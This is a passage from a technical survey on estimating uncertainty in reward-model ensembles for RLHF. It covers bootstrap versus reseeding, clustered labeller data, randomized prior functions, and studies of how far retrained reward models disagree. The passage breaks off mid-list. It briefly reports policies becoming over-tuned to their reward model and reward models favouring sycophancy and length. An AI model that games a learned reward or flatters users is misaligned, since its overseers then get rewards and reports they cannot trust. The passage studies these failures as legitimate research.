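This is a good estimate of the total if resampled datasets differ from one another as new datasets would, and if the seed variance is similar on a resampled dataset. The seed variance may be somewhat larger on a resampled dataset, because it has only 63% of the distinct comparisons and so constrains the network less.

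Neither method measures an error that all runs have in common. If $g^*$ is the true gap, the mean squared error of a single run is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-g^*)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[g]-g^*\big)^2+V_{\text{seed}}+V_{\text{data}}.$$

Suppose the longer of two responses is worse, with a true reward gap of −0.5, but the annotators favour long answers, so training runs average +0.5. If the total standard deviation is 0.2, a perfect bootstrap gives a spread of 0.2, while the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{1+0.04}$, or about 1.02. Resampling can't expose the bias because every resampled comparison comes from the same annotators. A later section describes experiments on human preferences that found errors of this kind.

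### Why the spread is not the error of the average

Developers often use the ensemble's mean score. It is tempting to treat the spread as the standard error of that mean, or to divide it by $\sqrt K$ as one would for $K$ independent measurements. Neither is correct. All members of a reseeded ensemble share a dataset, so averaging them reduces only the seed noise, and the variance of their mean is

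$$V_{\text{data}}+\frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{K}.$$

With $V_{\text{data}}=0.04$, $V_{\text{seed}}=0.09$ and ten members, the standard error of the mean is $\sqrt{0.049}$, or about 0.22. The spread across members is about 0.30, which overestimates the standard error, and dividing the spread by $\sqrt{10}$ gives about 0.09, which is less than half the right value. If $V_{\text{seed}}$ were 0.01 instead, the spread would be 0.10 and the standard error 0.20, so the spread would be too small.

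With the first set of numbers, a bootstrap ensemble with fresh seeds would have a spread of about $\sqrt{0.13}$, or 0.36, which approximates the standard error of one reward model trained once on the full dataset. The average of ten bootstrap members has a smaller standard error, about 0.23 if the gap responds smoothly to changes in the data. To calculate the standard error of an average, a developer needs separate estimates of $V_{\text{seed}}$ and $V_{\text{data}}$, which the grid of seeds and resampled datasets described earlier provides.

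### An example with 400 comparisons

Efron's simplest example is a sample of zeros and ones with mean $\bar x$, where the bootstrap variance of the mean is $\bar x(1-\bar x)/n$. Repeated comparisons of two fixed responses have this form. Suppose 400 independent annotators compare responses A and B, and 280 prefer A. The Bradley-Terry model has one unknown, the gap $g$, and the best fit makes the predicted win rate equal to the observed one:

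$$\sigma(\hat g)=0.7,\qquad \hat g=\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.847.$$

The win rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/400}$, about 0.023. Near 0.7, a small change in the win rate changes the gap by $1/(0.7\times0.3)$, or about 4.8, times as much. The standard error of the gap is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{400\times0.7\times0.3}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{84}}\approx0.109.$$

The bootstrap recovers this number without the formula. A resampled dataset has 280 wins for A on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. One with 271 wins gives a gap of 0.742, and one with 289 gives 0.957. Over many resamples, the standard deviation of the gap is about 0.109. The coin-toss weights that Gleave and Irving used give the same answer. Keeping each of the 280 wins and 120 losses with probability one half gives the log of the ratio a variance of about $1/280+1/120=1/84$.

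Reseeding gives a spread of zero. The loss is

$$L(g)=-0.7\log\sigma(g)-0.3\log\sigma(-g),$$

and its second derivative, $\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)$, is positive everywhere. The loss is convex with a single minimum, so every run that trains to completion ends at 0.847 whatever its seed. A thousand seeds would agree perfectly, although a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.63 to 1.06, which corresponds to win rates between 65% and 74%. Here $V_{\text{seed}}$ is zero and $V_{\text{data}}$ is 0.0119.

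### When the bootstrap is valid for linear reward models

The same reasoning extends to a reward model with many features, provided that the features are fixed, as they are for a linear head on a frozen backbone. Fitting such a head is, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey, a logistic regression on differences between feature vectors. For comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second, $Y_i$ the label and $p_i=\sigma(\eta^\top z_i)$ the predicted probability. As the number of comparisons grows, the fitted weights $\hat\eta$ approach a Gaussian distribution around the best-fitting weights $\eta^*$:

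$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\eta-\eta^*)\to\mathcal N\big(0,\;H^{-1}GH^{-1}\big),$$

$$H=\mathbb E\big[p(1-p)\,zz^\top\big],\qquad G=\mathbb E\big[(Y-p)^2\,zz^\top\big].$$

The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and $G$ measures how noisy the loss gradient is. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the two are equal and the covariance reduces to $H^{-1}$. For two responses whose features differ by a vector $v$, the estimated gap then has a variance of about $v^\top H^{-1}v/n$. In the example with 400 comparisons, $z$ is always 1 and $H$ is 0.21, so the variance is again $1/84$.

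The bootstrap estimates this covariance correctly in large samples if the following conditions hold.

- The comparisons are independent draws from one distribution.
- There are many more comparisons than features.
- The feature differences vary in every direction, so that $H$ has an inverse. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel and have to be left out.
- No set of weights ranks every training pair correctly. Otherwise the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and there is no finite best fit.
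- Training reaches the minimum. Early stopping or a strong penalty can bias the scores, and the spread doesn't include that bias.

The bootstrap still estimates $H^{-1}GH^{-1}$ when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong and $G$ and $H$ differ, because resampling whole comparisons reproduces the variation in both. In that case, $\eta^*$ is only the closest fit the model allows, and the covariance describes variation around that fit, not the fit's distance from people's actual preferences.

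### Comparisons from the same labeller

Preference datasets usually break the independence condition, because each labeller contributes many comparisons and has some stable tastes. If every labeller contributes $m$ comparisons and any two from the same person have correlation $\rho$, the variance of an average is larger than the independent-data formula gives by a factor known as the design effect:

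$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

If 40 labellers each make 1,000 comparisons, and comparisons by the same labeller have a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is $1+999\times0.01=10.99$. Naive standard errors are then about 3.3 times too small, and the 40,000 comparisons carry as much information as about 3,640 independent ones.

If A beats B 70% of the time overall, even a correlation of 0.01 means that individual labellers' rates have a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. Accounting for this small correlation raises the standard error of the gap from the naive 0.011 to the correct 0.036. Collecting unlimited further comparisons from the same 40 people would reduce the correct standard error only to 0.035, while spreading the 40,000 comparisons over 80 people would reduce it to 0.027.

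A bootstrap that resamples individual comparisons reproduces the naive figure, because it treats each one as a separate draw. The remedy is to resample labellers:

1. Draw 40 labellers from the 40, with replacement.
2. Include all the comparisons of each labeller drawn, twice for someone who came up twice.
3. Train a reward model on the result with a fresh seed.
4. Repeat for each member.

The coin-toss scheme needs an even smaller change, one toss per labeller instead of one per comparison. Both schemes need a reasonable number of labellers. With five labellers, the resampling variance of a simple average is a fifth too small in expectation, and individual estimates of that variance are very noisy. With one labeller, such as an AI judge that labels the whole dataset, there is nothing to resample and no way to estimate how another judge would have differed.

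Comparisons are also clustered by prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, all from one person's reading of one prompt. If the same prompts go to many labellers, the resampling has to account for clustering by both prompt and labeller. The size of the correction varies by feature. If labellers disagree mainly about length, standard errors that ignore clustering will be far too small for the weight on length and nearly right for the weight on a feature that everyone values equally.

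### Labellers who differ in reliability

Another approach is to put differences between labellers into the model. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume one reward function for everyone but let its influence on choices depend on a labeller's characteristics $c$, such as age, education and familiarity with language models:

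$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,c)=\sigma\Big(w_\gamma(c)\,\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big).$$

A labeller with $w=1$ follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and, when one response's reward is one point higher, picks that response 73% of the time. A labeller with $w=2$ picks it 88% of the time, one with $w=0$ chooses at random, and one with a negative $w$ tends to choose the worse response. The scale of $w$ has to be fixed in advance, because doubling every $w$ and halving every reward would leave the predictions unchanged.

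The unknown parameters $\gamma$ add uncertainty to the reward weights $\eta$. If $\mathcal I$ is the information matrix for both sets of parameters, which plays the role of $H$, the covariance of the reward weights in large samples is

$$\frac1n\Big(\mathcal I_{\eta\eta}-\mathcal I_{\eta\gamma}\mathcal I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}\mathcal I_{\gamma\eta}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The subtracted term is the information lost because the same data must also determine $\gamma$. With one parameter of each kind, if $\mathcal I_{\eta\eta}=4$ and the other entries are 1, the information about $\eta$ falls from 4 to 3 and the standard error rises by about 15%. In simulations with five unknown parameters, nominal 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95% of the time with 600.

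This loss is convex in the reward weights or in $\gamma$ when the other is held fixed, but not in both together. Liu, Lu and Sun's convergence guarantee therefore holds only when optimization starts close enough to the true values. Without such a start, different seeds could reach different solutions, so reseeding would be informative here even with fixed features.

The method was applied to PRISM, using 2,048 fixed features and 42,306 comparisons from 1,500 annotators. Being aged 55 to 64 raised the estimated reliability by 0.283 relative to a baseline group, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289. This interval seems too narrow because the theory treats the comparisons as independent, although each annotator contributed about 28 on average. The evidence about an age group depends largely on how many people of that age took part. Resampling annotators would be a good way to check the interval.

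Liu, Lu and Sun's intervals for the gap between two responses' scores are probably too wide. They add the variances of the two scores as if the errors were independent, on the grounds that the responses come from different language models. But both scores use the same estimated weights, so part of the error is common to both and cancels in the gap. The formula $v^\top H^{-1}v/n$ accounts for this cancellation. They report two examples, with estimated gaps of 0.022 (interval −1.138 to 1.183) and 1.546 (interval 0.384 to 2.708). Both intervals extend about 1.16 on either side of the estimate, which suggests that a component common to most responses dominates the variance.

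Zephyr-7B-beta had a win rate of 50.4% against Dolly-v2-7B over 805 prompts, or six more wins than losses, when intervals that contained zero counted as ties. Overly wide intervals could explain this near-even result, since they would turn real differences into ties, but so could a weak reward model.

### Too many features for the data

In the large-sample theory, the number of comparisons grows while the number of features $d$ stays fixed. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, studied linear regression where $d$ is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations. Their simulations used well-behaved data with 500 observations and tested only whether the bootstrap gave a correct confidence interval for one coefficient.

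Resampling whole observations, which corresponds to resampling comparisons, made the intervals too wide. For least squares with Gaussian features, the bootstrap overestimated the variance by a factor of about 1.3 at $d/n=0.3$ and about 3 at $d/n=0.5$. At $d/n=0.5$, the intervals were 80% wider than necessary, and for some heavier-tailed features they were 3.5 times as wide as necessary. One reason is that a bootstrap sample has only 63% of the distinct observations, so each refit is harder than the original fit. Once $d/n$ exceeds 0.63, a resample usually has fewer distinct observations than features, so the fit has no unique solution.

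Another bootstrap method keeps the features and resamples the regression's residuals. Its intervals were instead too narrow, because fitted residuals are smaller than the true errors. Nominal 95% intervals missed the true coefficient 10% to 15% of the time at $d/n=0.3$ and about 20% of the time at 0.5. The equivalent method for preference data would keep the response pairs and draw new labels from the fitted probabilities. An overfitted reward model puts those probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so the new labels would vary too little.

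A further problem with logistic regression is that it has no finite best fit when some set of weights ranks every pair correctly. By a classical geometric result, if the labels are coin flips, this happens with high probability when there are fewer than two comparisons per feature. The threshold for the original dataset is therefore $d/n=0.5$. A bootstrap sample contains only 63% of the distinct comparisons, so its threshold is about 0.32. Between these two ratios, the original dataset typically has a best fit but its resamples typically don't. Informative labels are easier to separate, which lowers both thresholds.

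Large preference datasets are well below these ratios. The ratio is about 0.05 in the PRISM analysis and would be 0.04 for a head with 4,096 features trained on the 92,858 summary comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the same head would have a ratio of 0.41, and bootstrap members could then have extreme scores determined mainly by when training stopped.

El Karoui and Purdom found that less variable bootstrap weights could correct the variance estimate, but the right weights depend on the distribution of the features. At $d/n=0.5$, setting the weight parameter to 0.95 instead of the correct 0.92 made the estimate about 30% too large. *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (Liang and Ma, 2026) draws new observations from a generative model trained on the data instead of from the empirical distribution. Its experiments show better-calibrated variances for linear models but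 do not cover preference data. Clustering makes naive bootstrap standard errors too small and high dimension makes them too large, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

### Where there are no data

When the whole network trains, the parameters far outnumber the comparisons, many settings fit equally well, and none of the conditions above guarantees a valid bootstrap. Resampling can also fail for a simpler reason, because it can't produce a loss that the dataset doesn't contain. If A had won 20 comparisons out of 20, every ordinary resample would consist of 20 wins, so all members would train on identical data and, apart from seed effects, give the same gap. But if A's true win rate were 86%, it would still win 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

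Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show the same failure in a small regression. The data are 11 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, with a target of 5 at the rightmost point and 0 at the others. They fitted neural networks with two hidden layers of 20 units and looked at the predictions beyond the data. Reseeded networks fitted every point and agreed almost everywhere. Bootstrapped networks disagreed widely to the right of the data, because some resamples (about 35% in an ordinary bootstrap) omit the rightmost point. To the left they had almost no spread, however far from the data, because the nearby targets were zero in every resample.

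Reward models in an ensemble may extrapolate in the same way to kinds of response that the comparisons don't cover, and their spread will then be small where the evidence is weakest. Linear heads with random starting weights are a partial exception because they continue to differ on features that the data leave undetermined, but heads that all start from zero have no such spread.

Osband and colleagues propose giving each member its own random function as a prior:

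1. Initialise a trainable network $f_k$ for member $k$.
2. Create a noisy version of the dataset, for example by bootstrap resampling.
3. Draw a second network $p_k$ with random weights and never train it.
4. Train $f_k$ so that the sum $f_k+p_k$ fits the noisy dataset.
5. Use $f_k+p_k$ as the member's prediction.

Where there are data, $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$, and the members nearly agree. Elsewhere, $f_k$ isn't trained to compensate, so each member's $p_k$ affects its prediction. In a reward model, $p_k$ would have to depend on the response, because a function of the prompt alone would add the same offset to every response and cancel from every comparison.

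### Ensembles as approximate Bayesian posteriors

In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution describes which functions are plausible before any data arrive, and updating it on the data gives the posterior. Osband and colleagues prove that in linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, an ensemble can sample from the posterior exactly. Let the noise variance be $\sigma^2$ and the prior variance of each weight $\lambda$. For each member, add fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every target to get $\tilde y_i$, draw weights $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, and minimise

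$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\tilde y_i-\theta^\top x_i\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\big\|\theta-\tilde\theta\big\|^2.$$

A case with one weight shows why both kinds of randomness are necessary. Suppose $n$ noisy readings measure the weight directly, and the noise and prior variances are both 1. Each ensemble member's solution is $\theta=(\sum_i\tilde y_i+\tilde\theta)/(n+1)$. The standard deviation across members is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, the same as the posterior's. The table compares this with ensembles that leave out one kind of randomness.

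| Readings | Posterior, or both ingredients | Noisy targets only | Random prior weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.010 |

Noisy targets alone, which are close to a plain bootstrap, are accurate when there are plenty of data and useless when there are none. Random prior weights alone are accurate when there are no data, but with 99 readings they understate the uncertainty tenfold. *ActiveUltraFeedback* and *RewardUQ* use a penalty that keeps small heads near their random starting points, which provides the random prior weights. If all the heads train on the same labels, their spread behaves like the last column. Giving each head its own resample would supply the missing variation in the training data.

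Reseeding also has a Bayesian interpretation. In a linear model with squared loss and more weights than observations, gradient descent from random Gaussian weights changes the weights only in directions that the data constrain, until the model fits every target exactly. The weights keep their starting values in all other directions. The trained weights are exact samples from the posterior of a model in which the targets contain no noise. Such an ensemble therefore represents uncertainty about directions the data do not constrain, but treats every label as certain. That is a poor assumption for preferences, since labellers of Reddit summaries agreed only about 71% of the time.

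These equivalences don't hold exactly for neural networks or for the Bradley-Terry loss. In the 2018 experiments of Osband and colleagues, the choice of prior made a large difference. On control problems with rare rewards, pulling the weights towards their random starting values helped little, while adding untrained networks let the system solve much larger problems. On a task of swinging up and balancing a pole, only the version with untrained networks earned any positive reward. They argue that this is because a penalty on a very large number of weights only weakly controls a few outputs. They tested value functions for exploration, so their results don't show which prior suits a small reward head.

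They also multiplied the untrained networks by a scale factor. With a small factor, the system settled early on doing nothing, and with a large one, learning took longer. The developer of a reward model would have to choose this factor, just as they would have to choose the strength of the penalty on small heads, and the choice would largely determine the spread on responses far from the data.

A finetune ensemble makes a stronger assumption because all its members share the same pretrained weights. This corresponds to a prior that is uncertain about the reward head but certain about the initial weights of every other layer. Pretrain ensembles relax this assumption by starting each member from a separately pretrained model.

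## Repeated-training studies of how far identical pipelines disagree

Theory explains what the disagreement among retrained reward models estimates, but measuring its size takes many runs of the same training procedure. Eisenstein and colleagues' 2023 experiment, for which they pretrained their own T5 models, is the most complete because it varied the pretraining seed and the reward-training seed separately.

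### Five pretrainings and five reward trainings

They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same labelled data with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, or 225 in all.

- TL;DR: score summaries of Reddit posts, after training on comparisons of summaries.
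- Helpfulness: score an assistant's next reply in a conversation. Half of a set of 44,000 comparisons went to the reward models and half to the policy.
- XSum/NLI: score whether a news article supports its summary. These models trained on labels for single examples, so they have no free offset.

The labelled data never changed, so the experiment gives no information about the effect of collecting different comparisons.

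The 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on validation data. At the XL size, accuracy on TL;DR averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The largest standard deviation for any task and size was 1.2 points.

Even this small variation matters when developers compare two training recipes. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so a one-point improvement measured on one run of each recipe could easily be chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the same problem in finetuned language models other than reward models. Rerunning one recipe with new seeds produced roughly twice the variance that comes from having a limited number of test questions, which is the variance that error bars usually measure.

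Models with equal accuracy can also make different predictions. Two models that are each wrong on 28.6% of comparisons never disagree if they make the same mistakes, disagree on 41% of comparisons if their mistakes are independent, and disagree on 57% if their mistakes never overlap.

### Agreement on the policy's responses

Eisenstein and colleagues therefore tested the reward models on new responses from a policy. They had each model score the same set of responses to a prompt and counted how often two models gave the same response the highest score. They also recorded how other members scored each model's top response. The table gives the results for sets of 16, where two random choices would match 6% of the time. The last two columns, calculated from their average scores, give the share of a model's apparent improvement that also appeared in other members' scores.

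| Task and size | Validation accuracy | Same choice, separate pretrainings | Same choice, shared pretraining | Gain confirmed, separate pretrainings | Gain confirmed, shared pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 65.8% | 45% | 70% | 81% | 95% |
| TL;DR, large | 69.3% | 39% | 65% | 75% | 93% |
| TL;DR, XL | 71.4% | 40% | 57% | 76% | 89% |
| Helpfulness, base | 66.7% | 41% | 62% | 79% | 93% |
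| Helpfulness, large | 68.5% | 41% | 58% | 80% | 90% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 69.2% | 44% | 55% | 81% | 89% |

Two reward models from separate pretrainings gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Many of these disagreements were between answers that both models scored highly. On TL;DR at the XL size, a single random response scored 0.67 on average. The response that a model scored highest out of 16 averaged 2.45 from that model, a gain of 1.78. Models from other pretrainings gave the same responses an average of 2.02, a gain of 1.35, or 76% as much. About a quarter of the apparent improvement thus depended on which pretrained model the developer started from and which seed they used for reward training.

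These percentages also show where the disagreement comes from. Suppose two members' scores for responses to one prompt have the same standard deviation and a correlation of $\rho$. When one member picks its favourite, the other's score rises on average by $\rho$ times as much, so the share of the gain that carries over is an estimate of $\rho$. If the scores are Gaussian, the probability that the two members prefer the same response out of two is

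$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

For TL;DR at the XL size, this formula gives 77% for separate pretrainings and 85% for a shared one, close to the measured rates of 78% and 86%.

On this model, 76% of the variance in a member's scores for a prompt was common to all 25 members. The pretraining seed accounted for another 13% and the reward-training seed for the remaining 11%. The reward-training seed's share grew with model size, from 5% to 7% to 11% on TL;DR and from 7% to 10% to 11% on helpfulness. Reseeding only the reward training, as finetune ensembles do, would therefore have captured about a quarter to a third of the disagreement at the base size and about half at the XL size. Finetune ensembles may miss less of the disagreement in larger models, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the leaderboard in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes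 reward models with 70 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as T5-XL.

### Disagreement as a lower bound on error

When two members prefer different responses and one response really is better, exactly one member is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. The XL models from separate pretrainings disagreed on 22% of pairs of TL;DR summaries, so they were wrong on at least 11% of pairs on average. For best-of-16, they chose different answers 60% of the time, so on average they missed the best answer at least 30% of the time.

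Agreement gives no corresponding upper bound, because the members could all be wrong together. The same XL models contradicted the human label on 28.6% of the TL;DR validation comparisons. Noisy labels explain only part of this, since a larger T5 model trained on the same data contradicted 20.5%. Repeated training alone could not have revealed this gap without human labels and a better model for comparison.

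Eisenstein and colleagues describe the reward as underspecified: models that perform equally well on data like the training data can behave differently on other data, because the training data fit several reward functions. Suppose that in every training comparison the better response is one unit higher in quality and also one unit longer. Consider the rewards

$$r=a\times\text{quality}+(2-a)\times\text{length}.$$

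Every value of $a$ puts the better response ahead by two points, so the training loss is the same for all of them. If one response in a new pair is one unit longer but one unit worse than the other, it leads by $2-2a$. A member with $a=1.5$ correctly puts it one point behind, while a member with $a=0.5$ puts it one point ahead. If different seeds give members different values of $a$, the spread in their scores reveals the problem. But if training tends to favour length and every seed ends at 0.5, all the members agree on the wrong answer.

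*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also argues that limited preference data can't distinguish the true reward from incorrect alternatives. It lists keywords, length and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as features that reward models favour regardless of quality.

### Agreement during reinforcement learning

Optimising a policy moves its responses away from the training comparisons, so underspecification should matter more as training continues. To check this on TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries of each validation post from the current policy every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and ranked them with every reward model. They calculated the Spearman rank correlation between pairs of models, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 on average for unrelated ones.

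The average correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was substantially lower for models from separate pretraining runs. The paper concluded that the policy becomes highly tuned to the particular reward model that trains it.

Some of the fall may instead occur because reinforcement learning often makes a policy's responses to a prompt more alike, and similar responses are harder to rank consistently. If real differences in quality contribute a variance of 3 to each member's scores and independent errors contribute 1, the correlation between two members is $3/(3+1) = 0.75$. If the real differences shrink to a variance of 1.5 while the errors stay the same, the correlation is $1.5/(1.5+1) = 0.6$, even though the reward models are no less accurate on any single response. Scoring a fixed set of varied responses alongside the policy's own would help separate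 the two effects. In either case, the policy learns from rankings that depend more on the choice of reward model. Ensembles of these models trained better policies than single members did, but their members still shared some errors, which a later section describes.

### Ten heads and their offsets

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024, revised October 2026), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan measured how much ten members disagreed on four datasets from RewardBench, a benchmark of accepted and rejected responses. For each prompt, they calculated the variance of the ten scores for the accepted response and of the ten differences between the accepted and rejected responses' scores. Scores are on a scale from 1 to 20.

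| Dataset | Score variance, median | Score variance, mean | Difference variance, median | Difference variance, mean | Share specific to the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 4.22 | 1.38 | 2.37 | 28% |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 | 4.95 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 8% |
| Safety | 5.14 | 5.56 | 0.85 | 1.56 | 14% |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 4.71 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1% |

The two measures rank the datasets differently. Chat has the lowest variance of scores but the highest variance of differences, so someone who used the variance of scores to find the prompts with the most uncertain preferences would look in Chat last.

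Offsets explain the contrast. Suppose each member's score is the sum of an offset for the prompt and a separate part for the response, and that the parts for the two responses are independent with the same variance $v$. The offset cancels from the difference, leaving a variance of $2v$. Half the mean difference variance therefore estimates $v$, and dividing it by the mean score variance gives the last column. The remainder is the estimated share due to offsets, which is 72% on Chat and 99% on Reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues' figures suggest that offsets explain most of the variation in scores, although they write only that offsets can partly explain it.

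The remaining variance on Chat is large. Its mean of 2.37 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the scores keep the scale of the Bradley-Terry loss, a change of that size would move a predicted preference from 50% to 82%.

The low figure for Reasoning is harder to interpret. The members may all strongly prefer the same solution, or they may give both solutions nearly equal scores because the correct and incorrect ones differ in only a few words. A standard deviation of 0.3 is small if one response leads by 3 points, but if the lead is 0.1 points, members would often prefer different responses. Publishing the average lead, or the share of members that prefer each response, would show which explanation is right.

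The main text calls the ten members "independently trained", and a caption says they were trained independently on the same dataset. The appendix describes the construction covered earlier, ten linear heads on one frozen copy of Gemma-2B. A caption there says the members differ only in their heads and so disagree only in how they use the same representation.

The table therefore doesn't measure how far ten complete training runs would disagree. Its figures could understate that disagreement because the heads can't differ in the layers they share, or overstate it because part of the heads' spread, including the large offsets, may be left over from their random starting weights. Scoring the benchmark with the nine new heads before training would show how much of the spread was there from the start.

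The T5 experiment is better evidence about complete runs because every layer was trainable in each run. Offsets also can't affect its agreement figures, because Eisenstein and colleagues based them on choices among responses to the same prompt.

### Different base models

Starting from a different company's language model is a larger change than reseeding the pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models tended to rank words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love". The pattern reversed for prompts about the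 worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

Differences in developer and training data don't explain the whole pattern among these reward models. An earlier study by some of the same researchers included two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings. The difference reappeared, and they found it surprisingly durable when they varied the source and amount of preference data.

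They also found the difference in the language models before any reward training. Because the optimal policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_0e^{r/\beta}$, any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ define an implied reward,

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+C(x),$$

which is the reward that would turn the first model into the second. They weighted the log ratio by the average probability that the two models give each word, so that words neither would use don't dominate. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

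These results show that differences from pretraining can persist through reward training. Ensemble members built on one base model would probably share its tendency, and if so, the spread of their predictions would not reveal it. Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and training data as well as in their random seeds, so the results don't show how much changing only the pretraining seed would change a reward model's values.

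Mixing base models would make an ensemble more diverse, but it could also make some members less suitable for training the policy. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can give significantly worse results when the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages. They tested single reward models, so it is unclear how much worse the results would be with an ensemble in which only some members came from another lineage.

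### Training new policies on a learned reward

In simulated control tasks, researchers know the true reward, so they can test whether a learned reward produces good behaviour more than once. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They first trained a reward model together with a policy, called the sampler, that supplied the clips for comparison. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy, called the relearner, from random initial weights. If the reward model has captured the task, the relearner should do about as well as the sampler.

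Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot earns reward for running forward. Simulated labellers made 2,000 comparisons in each run. McKinney and colleagues varied how long the sampler trained, with 1 million environment steps at one setting and 8 million at another. At each setting, they trained ten reward models and five relearners on each model, for 50 relearners.

Samplers that trained for longer earned more true reward, but the relearners trained on their reward models earned less, so choosing a reward model by its sampler's performance alone would have selected the worse one for training a new policy. A longer-trained sampler soon produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons contain little information about poor behaviour or how to improve on it. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model then overfits to good behaviour and gives poor guidance to a new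 policy, which starts by moving at random.

They could look at the errors directly in a smaller task. The agent moved around a 20-by-20 grid, divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and earned reward for staying in the inner half. Over 20 seeds, some relearners trained on a single reward model did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The samplers had spent most of their time in the inner half, so the comparisons barely covered the outer half, and some reward models mistakenly gave very high scores to cells there. A relearner could then settle in one of those cells.

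McKinney and colleagues trained an ensemble of five bootstrapped members, normalised each member's scores and used the average as the reward. With this ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging reduces errors that the members don't share. For example, if one member wrongly gives a cell 10 points and the other four give it none, the average is only 2. The ensemble barely affected the samplers, so its benefit appeared only when a new policy trained on the reward. Members differed in both their data and their initial weights, so this experiment doesn't show whether resampling was necessary or new seeds would have been enough.

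Longer sampler training did not always harm relearners. In a simpler 10-by-10 grid with a single goal, the learned reward moved further from the true one after about 400,000 steps, but relearners still performed about as well as before. The distance was measured with EPIC, which ignores differences in scale between reward functions.

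## Tests of whether disagreement predicts error

Disagreement among reward models is useful only if it is larger on inputs they score wrongly. Testing this requires knowing how wrong each prediction is, but ordinary preference data record only which response one person picked. A model that correctly gives a response a 70% chance of winning will still seem wrong on 30% of such comparisons.

### Calibration and flagging individual errors

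A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often responses win, so that responses given a 70% chance win about 70% of the time. Developers check this by sorting comparisons into bins by predicted probability and measuring the gap between each bin's average prediction and its win rate. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

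A calibrated ensemble can still make large individual errors, because calibration concerns averages. Suppose an ensemble's mean prediction is 70% on each of 1,000 comparisons. The true probability is 70% on 600 of them, 95% on 200 and 45% on the other 200. The average true probability is 70%, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, but 400 of its predictions are off by 25 percentage points.

Two ensembles can both make these mean predictions, and so have identical calibration plots, but differ in where their members disagree. Suppose the members of ensemble A disagree most on the 400 wrong predictions, while the members of ensemble B disagree most on 400 comparisons unrelated to the errors. If a developer sends the 400 most disputed comparisons to human reviewers, the reviewers can catch all 400 errors with ensemble A but only about 160 with ensemble B.

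In 2022, Gleave and Irving found that their reward models' predictions were well calibrated on summaries of Reddit posts and on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data. Calibration improved with more data and larger models. Even the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, agreed with the human labels on only 64.8% of the Reddit test comparisons. An inaccurate model can still be well calibrated if most of its predictions are close to 50%.

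### The oracle-labeller experiment

To test the spread itself, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labellers with a model whose probabilities they knew:

1. Train a reward model, called the oracle, on the full set of human comparisons.
2. Take a subset of the comparisons and draw a new label for each from the oracle's prediction. If the oracle gives the first summary an 80% chance, label it the winner with probability 0.8.
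3. Train an ensemble on the new labels.
4. For each test comparison, compute the variance of the members' win probabilities.
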